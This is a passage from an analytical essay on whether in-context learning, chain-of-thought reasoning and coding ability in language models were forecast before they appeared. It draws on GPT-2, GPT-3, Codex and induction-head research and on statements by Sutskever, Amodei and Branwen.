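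A hypothesis first published alongside its result can't count as a forecast, because readers can't check when the researchers adopted it, how confident they were, or what else they expected that didn't happen. The cost of training GPT-3 shows that OpenAI expected something valuable, but lower loss and better results after fine-tuning might have been enough to justify it. Most of the credit for foreseeing in-context learning therefore depends on the 2019 statement. That statement wasn't obvious, though. Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who looked at slowing progress on LAMBADA and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward."

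### Why it still surprised people

Some of the people with the best claim to have predicted in-context learning later called it a surprise. Sutskever co-authored the GPT-2 paper, which had speculated about this capability, but in The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020), he said that GPT-3 "exhibits a capability that no one thought possible."

He may have meant how useful it had become, since he went on to say that any layperson could provide examples in about five minutes "and get useful behavior out of it." OpenAI was also preparing to sell access to GPT-3, which gave him a reason to make it sound unprecedented. Either way, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI knew in advance how well few-shot prompting would work.

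In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen, who had no commercial stake in a model, lists "unpredicted meta-learning" among the reasons to distrust AI researchers' forecasts. Branwen writes that GPT-2 learned common tasks such as summarization, while GPT-3 learned to follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples. GPT-2 may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to develop general methods for learning from a prompt.

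"Unpredicted" is too strong, given what OpenAI published in 2019. OpenAI had already prompted GPT-2 to translate, so GPT-3 differed from it less in kind than Branwen implies. But Branwen is right that GPT-3 performed much better, and neither the GPT-2 paper nor its announcement predicted how much better.

### Networks that learn to learn

Research on meta-learning provided another basis for predicting in-context learning. Meta-learning trains a system slowly on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Brown and colleagues cite examples from 2001 and 2016, and the GPT-2 paper also discusses its approach in terms of meta-learning.

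Researchers usually designed systems to learn in context, but sometimes the ability emerged unplanned. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind were surprised to find it in agents they had trained by reinforcement learning, whichever architecture they used. Branwen quotes Botvinick's explanation that if a system has memory, if reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and if it trains on a series of related tasks, then "you can't avoid this happening." Branwen's other examples include OpenAI's robot hand. After training in millions of randomly varied simulations, its network inferred the physical properties of its current surroundings while operating.

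A language model comes close to meeting Botvinick's conditions. It has access to the preceding text, training shapes how it uses that text, and web pages contain a wide variety of related tasks. Someone who knew this work in 2018 could reasonably have predicted that a text predictor would learn to learn. But Botvinick was talking about reinforcement learning, and was describing something that had already surprised his team. His argument also doesn't cover how large a language model would have to be before the effect was useful.

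In 2026, Amodei told Patel that during the transition from GPT-1 to GPT-2, he had noticed that a model could complete the pattern in a list of house prices and floor areas. He said the model "does linear regression. Not great, but it does it," without having seen that exact thing before.

If his memory is accurate, he had private evidence of in-context learning on a task much less familiar than translation. The anecdote is weak evidence of a forecast, because he told it some seven years later and it describes what a model had done, not what he expected from the next one. The model also may not have been fitting a line. Web text contains many property listings, and a model could have used what it learned from them to produce a plausible price for a house of a given size.

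### Did GPT-3 learn tasks or recognize them?

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether few-shot prompting taught GPT-3 a new task or helped it identify one it had seen in training. They thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it probably learned from the prompt how to unscramble words, since it almost never managed this without examples.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested whether models learn from the examples in a prompt or rely on what they already know. They swapped the labels in the examples, so that a positive film review was marked "negative" and vice versa. A model that relies on what it already knows will ignore the swap, while one that learns from the examples will follow it and score below 50 percent against the true labels.

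The swap had little effect on most small models' answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance but no lower, so the examples disrupted its answers without making it follow the swapped labels. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5, and that of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31 percent. The PaLM results are better evidence that size was responsible, because the three PaLM models differ only in size, while OpenAI had not disclosed how its later model differed from GPT-3.

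In-context learning therefore covers at least two abilities. One is working out which familiar task a prompt calls for. GPT-3 was very good at this, and Radford and colleagues had predicted something close to it. The other, learning a rule that contradicts the training data, came with later models and doesn't appear in the forecasts of 2019 and 2020.

### The circuits behind it

Researchers have since found some of the mechanisms behind in-context learning. Language models like GPT-3 contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again. A head in an earlier layer has marked "Okafor" as following "Captain". The induction head, in a later layer, finds that mark and raises the probability that "Okafor"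 comes next.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning. These heads appear abruptly and very early in training, in models of any size with at least two layers. Other researchers have disputed how much induction heads explain. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) notes a finding that a different set of heads is responsible for in-context learning when a prompt contains examples of a task.

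The training data also matters. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that networks trained to classify images rely more on context when similar items come in clusters and when labels change their meaning from one sequence to the next. For text, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form only if pairs of tokens recur often enough and the second token follows the first reliably enough. When a tenth of all tokens were repeats of an earlier one, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not if it followed 20 percent of the time or less.

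This partly supports the intuition behind GPT-2. Radford and colleagues collected varied web pages so that the model would see many tasks, and they were right that in-context learning depends on what the training text contains. But they were thinking of demonstrations such as translated sentences, which induction heads don't need. Induction heads also form in artificial text, as long as each token influences the next and pairs of tokens recur often and reliably.

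Aoyama and colleagues also derived a formula for when the heads form:

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here N is the number of tokens the model has trained on, B is the number of sequences it processes in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The formula's predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference.

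For GPT-3, which trained on about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each update, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 1.1 billion tokens. For the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, which used smaller updates, it predicts about 0.3 billion. Both figures are rough, and the one for GPT-3 extends the formula to a far bigger model than any it was tested on, but both are under half a percent of the 300 billion tokens in the full training run. If they are roughly right, the smallest model had induction heads for almost all of its training and still benefited much less from examples in the prompt than GPT-3 did. Knowing when induction heads form would therefore not have been enough to predict in 2019 how good few-shot prompting would become.

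### Forecasts from inside a training run

Predictions of the circuits themselves have since become more precise. The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, but real runs vary. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point and recorded when each formed the earlier-layer head that induction depends on. That time predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction, with a median warning of 975 updates, or about 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 updates of warning, when the change was already under way.

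Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. Its predicted intervals were right in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule failed in a language designed to make the earlier head useful for other reasons, giving a false alarm in all 10 runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight improvement at copying repeated text.

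These are real forecasts of an ability, but making them requires already knowing the mechanism and looking inside the model while it trains. Researchers described that mechanism only after GPT-3. One circuit also doesn't account for everything people call in-context learning. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small models on several interleaved number sequences, each marked with a label. The models learned to restart the right sequence from its label alone well after they learned to continue one that had already resumed, and they used separate circuits for the two tasks. The team saw a similar gap on a translation task in OLMo, an openly released language model, which could produce the second token of an answer well before it could produce the first.

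### A verdict by kind of forecast

The loss forecasts of January 2020 were accurate, but they had no bearing on in-context learning without the further assumption that it would improve as loss fell. Brown and colleagues published that assumption only with their results. The general forecast that larger models would be more capable was also correct, but it did not specifically predict in-context learning, since it would have been just as correct if GPT-3 had needed fine-tuning for every task.

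In February 2019, OpenAI successfully forecast a specific ability. It explained why a language model should learn to perform tasks from text, showed weak evidence of this, and said that more compute and data would improve the ability. It deserves full credit for familiar tasks such as translation and answering questions, but less for tasks the model had to learn from the prompt, which OpenAI did not single out in advance.

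Neither the GPT-2 paper nor the announcement contained a quantified ability forecast, although the paper had enough data for a crude one. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of Natural Questions correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model, which therefore scored about 0.8 percent. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, these results imply a gain of 3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-3 has 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so its forecast score would be about 10 percent. GPT-3 scored 29.9 percent when given examples in the prompt, as GPT-2 had been. Some of the difference may come from Wikipedia, which OpenAI left out of GPT-2's training data and included in GPT-3's. But a forecaster who took the log-linear claim literally would have correctly predicted an improvement, though to only a third of the score GPT-3 reached.

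## Was chain-of-thought reasoning foreseen?

Nobody seems to have planned for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before answering, whereas OpenAI was looking for in-context learning when it trained GPT-3. Hobbyists discovered chain-of-thought reasoning by accident in July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper came out, and researchers didn't start measuring it systematically until late 2021.

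### Why written steps help

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect of chain-of-thought prompting with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to give the total immediately answered 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its working written out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

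GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the text passes through them once for each new token. A model that answers immediately has to do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass, keeping the 3 in its internal numbers. A model that writes out its steps can use one pass to add the 3 to the text. Later passes then have the 3 available from the first layer and only have to add 6. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, blamed this fixed amount of computation for much of language models' trouble with multi-step problems. Ninety-six layers may be plenty for two steps, but a long enough calculation will need more than any fixed number of layers.

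The extra computation doesn't explain the whole benefit. Wei and colleagues prompted LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning to build on. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model scored 6.4 percent with dots, 6.5 percent when it answered directly, and 14.3 percent when it wrote out reasoning steps first. Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either. The model had presumably never learned to calculate with dots, so the test doesn't rule out a role for extra computation, but it suggests that the content of the steps matters.

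A language model can also make mistakes in the steps it writes. Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* gives a simple calculation in which one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time solves the whole problem 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time, but at 60 percent, only 8 percent. A weak model may therefore do no better by writing out steps than by guessing.

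Branwen also suggests why models didn't write out their steps unprompted. People do most of their reasoning silently and publish the result, so a model that imitates their text will usually try to give the answer straight away.

### What GPT-3's users found

The idea that written steps help a neural network is older than GPT-3. In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model to solve algebra word problems by first generating an explanation in ordinary language. In 2019, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues did something similar for commonsense questions. Both groups trained their models on explanations, which were expensive to collect. Researchers also knew that a fixed amount of computation was a limitation, and some designed architectures to get around it. In 2016, for example, Alex Graves proposed networks that learn how long to compute.

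In July 2020, users found that they could get GPT-3 to reason step by step without special training or a new architecture. According to Branwen, users of OpenAI's programming interface and the game AI Dungeon noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication but could often succeed if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. Branwen's page of GPT-3 experiments describes one version in which the character was Holo, a wolf-girl from anime. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted examples that year.

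Also in 2020, Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* described getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. Robertson first asked GPT-3 how to break the task down, then used one copy to pick out the next number and another to keep the running total. GPT-3 made mistakes with larger sums. One commenter warned that people would tend to share the demonstrations in which it was hardest to tell how much of the work the human was doing. That is a fair reason to treat these posts as evidence that the ability existed, but not of how reliable it was.

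In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell generalized from these experiments in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They noted that a model has no "scratch space" when its first token must be the answer, and suspected that this partly explained why GPT-3 had barely beaten random guessing on some sections of a large exam. They proposed that for many tasks GPT-3 could already work through the problem and needed only a cue, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", rather than a human guide or a task-specific prompt.

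They had little evidence for this. In their example, GPT-3 had to apply a squaring function twice to 3. It wrote out its steps but got 27 instead of 81. Still, the claim did forecast an ability, and nobody tested it properly for 15 months.

### Scratchpads and worked examples

In late 2021, Nye and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the first large set of measurements of how well models do when they write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. When a model with 137 billion parameters had to evaluate polynomials after seeing four examples, the scratchpad raised its accuracy from 8.8 percent to 20.1. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on thousands of such problems, accuracy rose from 31.8 percent to 50.7. But a model trained on only 374 programming tasks predicted a program's output correctly 5 percent of the time with a scratchpad and 10 percent without.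 GPT-3's users had started posting examples of multi-step calculations more than a year earlier, yet Nye and colleagues wrote that they were surprised that existing models could do them at all.

Wei and colleagues, also at Google, first published their paper in January 2022 and later expanded it to include the company's PaLM models. Their method needed no training. They wrote eight example problems with the reasoning spelled out, put them in the prompt, and compared the results with those from the same examples with only the answers. They used the same eight examples for four of their five sets of math problems. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent:

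| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

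The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues say the technique helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but their results suggest a lower and less definite threshold. Written steps tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and improved even the 8-billion-parameter version on some easier problems. A safer summary is that written steps hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and began to give large gains on hard problems somewhere above that size.

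The GPT-3 rows exaggerate the effect of size because the largest model, text-davinci-002, also had newer training data than the others. PaLM shows the effect of size more clearly. Its best score of 56.9 percent slightly beat the previous record of 55 percent, set by a version of GPT-3 trained on GSM8K problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

The gains were largest on problems with several steps. On problems with only one step, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse with written reasoning (88.8 percent) than without it (90.9 percent), and on a set of commonsense questions its score fell from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

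### "Let's think step by step"

Because Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the model might have been learning to reason from them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then added a second phrase asking for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems.

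They also tried other phrases on MultiArith:

| Added phrase | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| None | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

The 78.7 figure is slightly inflated because it is the best result from 16 phrases tried on the same test. But six of the phrases scored above 70, including Reynolds and McDonell's from February 2021. Their claim that a general cue would be enough was right for arithmetic but wrong for commonsense questions, on which Kojima and colleagues found no gain.

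A five-word phrase can't teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in training. Text-davinci-002 was newer than GPT-3, but Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 models and found the same pattern. Accuracy barely rose with size when the models answered directly, but rose steeply when they wrote out their steps. The ability had therefore been in GPT-3 since 2020, though its published arithmetic scores gave little sign of it.

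### Why a fitted curve would have missed it

A forecaster in early 2022 who had only PaLM's answer-only scores would have seen accuracy on GSM8K rise 3.7-fold, from 4.9 percent to 17.9 percent, as the model grew 67.5-fold, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. If that rate continued, reaching 56.9 percent would take a model with about 23 trillion parameters, 43 times the size of the largest PaLM. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the existing 540-billion-parameter model scored 56.9 percent.

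A forecaster who knew about chain-of-thought prompting and tested it on small models would probably have concluded that it was useless. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 4.1 percent with written steps and 4.9 percent without them. Branwen calls this pattern "hidden scaling". A correct forecast would have required guessing both that people would ask for written steps and that larger models would be much better at using them.

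The evidence available in 2021 even seemed to favor the skeptics. Wei and colleagues cite DeepMind's work that year on its Gopher model as showing that larger models often improved little on reasoning tasks. A scaling proponent who expected reasoning to improve with size would have looked wrong on the standard tests until Wei and colleagues published their chain-of-thought results in January 2022.

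Forecasting an ability therefore also requires forecasting how people will draw it out, which can depend on luck and skill. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed to write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without the third person's attempt, the paper might have listed reversal among the tasks language models couldn't do. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, a blog post from MIT's CSAIL laboratory, describes designing such prompts as "more like art than science".

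Branwen had made the general point in a tweet on July 17, 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen wrote that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, the prompt or the settings were usually at fault. Wei and colleagues later argued similarly that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak draws the safety lesson that a company may not be able to find out everything a model can do before releasing it.

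This principle is correct, but people can use it to defend a bad forecast. If a predicted ability never appears, a proponent can always say that nobody has found the right prompt yet, just as they can always say that the model needs to be larger. To be testable, a 2019 forecast that models would reason would have had to specify how people could prompt the model, or at least set a date by which someone would have found a method that worked.

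### Did anyone name it before mid-2020?

Nobody appears to have predicted before mid-2020 that large language models would reason step by step if asked. Branwen, who followed GPT-3 closely and had good reason to credit other scaling proponents, writes that the technique "was not predicted but discovered empirically after model release". Someone may have predicted it privately or in an obscure post, but any such prediction had no visible influence on the people who later developed the method.

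Ling and colleagues came close to foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning in 2017, when they showed that a model could benefit from explaining its work. They didn't predict that a model trained only on ordinary text could do this without special training. In 2020, a team led by Vered Shwartz came closer by having GPT-2 and other models ask and answer background questions before attempting a commonsense problem, but their method was for one kind of question and required many hand-written prompts.

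The leading scaling proponents expected something different from chain-of-thought reasoning, or something vaguer. In 2017 emails, Sutskever listed the step from counting to multiplication to word problems among the things that still needed a new idea. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that a few years earlier people could reasonably have argued that language models would reach a limit because they couldn't reason or program, but that he and a few others hadn't expected this. If he remembers correctly, he was right about reasoning in general, but he didn't claim to have known that models would reason by writing out their steps.

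It seems unlikely that chain-of-thought reasoning was too obvious to need a forecast, because the GPT-3 paper reported poor multiplication scores without trying it, and Nye and colleagues were surprised by it. Teachers do tell students to show their work, and researchers at AI companies may have discussed the idea many times without publishing it. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on written solutions to GSM8K problems, apparently without inspiration from AI Dungeon. But the first people to know about it had spent weeks playing with the model, and a scaling law would not have helped them find it.

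### Models trained to reason

Prompting only draws out the reasoning a model has already learned, so the next step was to train models to reason better. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the simplest version of this training, a model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program checks the results, and the training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. The model can learn to check its work or start again without anyone writing examples of this.

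The scaling laws of 2020 did not predict chain-of-thought reasoning, because they have no term for how long a model reasons before it answers. Someone who extrapolated them perfectly to 2024 would have known the underlying model's loss, but not how much better it would do on a hard problem if it wrote thousands of tokens first.

Amodei came closest among the leading proponents to foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning, although he tells the story as an example of a mistake. After GPT-3, he had a fairly concrete idea that reinforcement learning (RL) might work better than further scaling. He told Patel that he had considered taking a model like those of 2020 and doing "as much RL as you've done pre training" (the initial training on text). Ordinary scaling then kept working for longer than he had expected, and he said in 2023 that he had not been "prescient" about this.

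A year later, his guess looked better, because reinforcement learning had proved a powerful addition to text prediction and companies had begun to spend heavily on it. But he had been thinking of it as a general alternative to scaling, and as he tells it, he didn't predict that it would produce long chains of reasoning. He may also have been too early. This kind of training needs some correct attempts to reward, and the small models in Wei and colleagues' tests almost never answered a GSM8K problem correctly. Nobody knows whether it would have worked well on a model from 2020. His account is also a recollection from 2023, not a forecast recorded at the time.

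Sutskever and Amodei had also given reinforcement learning a role, Sutskever in his 2017 hopes for self-play and Amodei in his Big Blob of Compute memo. But neither seems to have said then that it would teach a language model to reason in writing.

The most specific forecast came after chain-of-thought prompting was known. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen expected much larger gains over the next two years from written reasoning and from training models on their own output. One suggestion was to have a model invent hard questions, answer each of them many times, and train on the most common answers, so that it could keep improving without human help. This differs from checking answers against a known solution, but both methods have a model practice on problems and learn from its best attempts. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had already published a method for training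 a model on its own successful explanations.

Branwen also guessed that mathematics might be near a sudden leap, because language models could now be combined with written reasoning, search and more compute. This was one of many speculations in the essay, and Branwen hedged it with "perhaps" and attached no score. Another was that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which Branwen later marked as the most important wrong prediction on the list. The guess about mathematics has held up much better. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt in May 2026, almost six years after the deadline Sutskever had set in 2017 for AI to prove a long-standing unproven theorem.

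## Was coding ability foreseen?

In 2017 Sutskever expected AI to win programming competitions by 2020, but he didn't expect this ability to come from predicting text. GPT-3 learned to write short programs from code that happened to be on the web pages in its training data. OpenAI then deliberately trained models on code. By 2025 Amodei was predicting what percentage of programming AI would do by a given date.

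### What GPT-3 wrote

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen singled out a "(mostly working)" JavaScript tutorial from GPT-3's samples. It was about rotating arrays (shifting the items in a list so that those pushed off one end reappear at the other). Branwen found it odd that nothing in the standard benchmark scores suggested such output. The GPT-3 paper mentions code completion as a possible use of language models but includes no test of programming.

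In July 2020, people with early access to GPT-3 began posting demonstrations. The developer Sharif Shameem built a tool in which GPT-3 turned a plain description of a web page into code for its layout. According to The New York Times, Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, gave GPT-3 several English descriptions of phone apps, each paired with code for the design tool Figma. GPT-3 could then write code from a new description, such as one of a simple app for posting and viewing photos, and the code usually worked after "a tweak or two".

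This was few-shot prompting with English as the input and code as the output, and the argument in the GPT-2 paper covers it. If a model can learn to translate from web pages that contain translations, it should also learn to program from pages where someone asks a question in English and someone else answers in code. OpenAI did not include programming among the tasks it listed in February 2019, though anyone who believed the argument could have added it.

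### Who was surprised, and when

The New York Times reported in November 2020 that GPT-3's coding "surprised even the designers", and repeated the point in *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* (2021). These are the newspaper's words, not quotations from OpenAI's staff. Better evidence comes from the researchers themselves. Amodei told Midha in 2023 that GPT-3's simple Python programs had surprised him. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues, including Amodei, Sutskever, Kaplan and McCandlish, wrote that an "early investigation" of GPT-3 had revealed the ability. It excited them because OpenAI had not explicitly trained the model to write code.

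The July demonstrations can't have been what surprised them, because OpenAI had already shown a model that wrote code from English instructions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with the model at Microsoft's Build conference on May 20, 2020, about a week before the GPT-3 paper came out. WIRED later described it as a language model fine-tuned on code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Datamation paraphrased Altman as counting code generation among the "initially unexpected things" a large language model could do.

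OpenAI was therefore already training on code before the public had heard of GPT-3. It may have noticed GPT-3's coding ability early and followed it up quickly, which fits the order of events Chen and colleagues give for their own model. Or someone there may have thought from the start that code was worth training on, which would mean there was a private forecast, though none has become public.

OpenAI's public statements in 2020 don't suggest that it expected coding to become central. In a press statement about GPT-3 for that year's NeurIPS conference, Brown and colleagues named semantic search (searching by meaning) and conversational question answering as practical applications, but not programming. They also wrote that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling" and that GPT-3 would need new ideas.

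Outsiders disagreed about the May demonstration. A columnist for VentureBeat (2020) found it incredible but "not terribly practical", and was more interested in Microsoft's existing code-completion tool. The blogger dmm (2020), in *OpenAI code generation breakthrough*, called it a milestone. A commenter replied that OpenAI had simply matched English comments to a huge code database and picked the examples that worked. dmm answered that it would "probably become something ready quite soon", mainly because Altman had a reputation to lose. GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, 13 months later. dmm was right, but made the prediction after seeing the demonstration and based it more on Altman than on scale.

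### Training on code deliberately

Predicting that a model trained on Python will write Python takes much less foresight than predicting that a model trained on web pages will. Codex, which Chen and colleagues described in July 2021, is an example of the easier case. They collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on the result.

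To measure the result, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The problems have 7.7 tests on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to most published ones.

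The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with a single attempt, and the percentage it solved at least once in 100 attempts. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are general language models from outside OpenAI, trained on text that was about 8 percent GitHub code.

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
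| Codex | 12 million | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4 | 59.5 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |

A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no special training on code solved none of the problems when given one attempt at each. The smallest Codex model did better with a thousandth of the parameters. At these sizes, the amount of code in the training data mattered far more than the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues describe the score of zero as GPT-3's, but 12 billion is the only size they give for it, so the score may not apply to the 175-billion-parameter model that Shameem and Singer used.

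The team had also expected Codex to benefit from starting as a GPT model, since GPT's training on English should have helped it interpret the problem descriptions. To their surprise, models trained from scratch did just as well in the end, though they learned more slowly. The team suggested that the code dataset may have been so large that the earlier training made no difference. Whatever the reason, the result makes it harder to credit Codex's success to the general language ability that came with scaling up GPT.

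Once models were trained on code, though, performance improved very regularly with size. The loss on unseen code followed a power law in model size with an exponent of −0.13, so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for ordinary text in the 2020 scaling laws. HumanEval scores also rose smoothly, and the single-attempt score gained 8.2 points between 300 million and 2.5 billion parameters. A forecaster who extended that trend in a straight line against the logarithm of model size could have predicted 27.4 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.8.

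Codex still programmed poorly. Chen and colleagues thought that a strong student who had taken an introductory computer science course would solve more of HumanEval than Codex did. When they wrote problems that chained simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase and then removing every third character, each additional operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two or three. On competition-level problems from another test, a single attempt by Codex succeeded 0.02 percent of the time, and with 1,000 attempts per problem it solved 3.2 percent.

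### Code from ordinary web pages

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), a Google study published a month after the Codex paper, comes closer to testing whether models learn to program without anyone deciding to teach them. Its models had 244 million to 137 billion parameters and were trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. The training data did not specifically include source code files, but it did include tutorials and question-and-answer sites containing code. Those pages made up about two thirds of one percent of the text, and Google had somewhat oversampled them.

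The team gave the models short, beginner-level Python problems, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and sampled 80 programs for each problem. The largest model solved 59.6 percent of the problems with at least one of its 80 programs. This share rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. The share of all sampled programs that worked was much lower, and the team described it as less predictable.

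Ganguli and colleagues cited the second measure as an example of an abrupt jump. The share of programs that worked rose very little as models grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then went from 6 to 13 percent when the size about doubled. Both descriptions are accurate. If each program a model writes for a problem has a 1 percent chance of working, the model has a 55 percent chance of solving that problem in 80 attempts. It gets more than half the credit on the first measure while 99 percent of its programs still fail, so later gains in reliability show up mainly on the second.

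Some of the jump may also be due to the prompt. With one set of solved examples, the largest model solved 60 percent of the problems, but with many other sets it solved far fewer. On a small sample of 100 problems, even the first measure rose faster at the end than a straight line would, from 35 percent at 8 billion parameters to 48 at 68 billion and 63 at 137 billion. A forecaster who had only the smaller models could have predicted fairly well how many problems the largest would solve given many attempts, but would have found it harder to predict whether its first answer would work, which is what most users care about.

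A common objection in 2020 was that language models only reassembled what they had read. MIT Technology Review made it in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, comparing GPT-3's output to a scrapbook of snippets glued together. Austin and colleagues checked for copying and found that only 32 of their 974 problems had solutions with more than half their lines in the training data. They also wrote harder tests for 50 problems, and the number the model solved fell only from 33 to 29. But even their largest model generally couldn't predict a given program's output.

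If someone had predicted in 2019 that coding ability would emerge from ordinary web text, these results imply that the prediction would have been correct, provided the text included enough pages about programming. The results don't show that anyone made this prediction.

### "The specific direction of code"

In the 2023 interview in which Amodei admitted he had not known when models would learn to code, he also told Patel that models had been really weak at programming and mathematics until about six months earlier. So two years after Codex, he thought models had only recently started to program well.

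In early 2026 he told Patel that overall progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student, and were beginning to do professional work. But he made an exception for programming, where they had gone further: "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code."

Amodei's 2023 admission was about when coding ability first appears. By 2026 he had known for years that models could program, having co-written the Codex paper, so his second admission probably meant that he hadn't expected coding to get so far ahead of models' other abilities. Both admissions are believable because Anthropic owes much of its reputation to coding tools, and Amodei, as its chief executive, would have looked better claiming to have planned this.

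### Ninety percent of the code

Between those two interviews, Amodei made the best-known dated forecast about AI and programming. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

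The first part of his forecast is about a specific ability and includes a figure, 90 percent, and a deadline between June and September 2025. But he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

In the 2026 interview, Amodei said of the forecast, "That happened, at least at some places," and named Anthropic and many of the people using its models. The original forecast didn't include the qualifier "at least at some places," and without it the forecast failed. Listeners in March 2025 would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, and Amodei doesn't claim that AI was writing 90 percent of that by September. He may well have been right about some places, but the evidence is his own report about his own company, which could also help the forecast come true by telling its engineers to use Claude. He also remembered making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, when it had been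 about eleven, which makes it harder to tell whether he thinks even Anthropic met the deadline.

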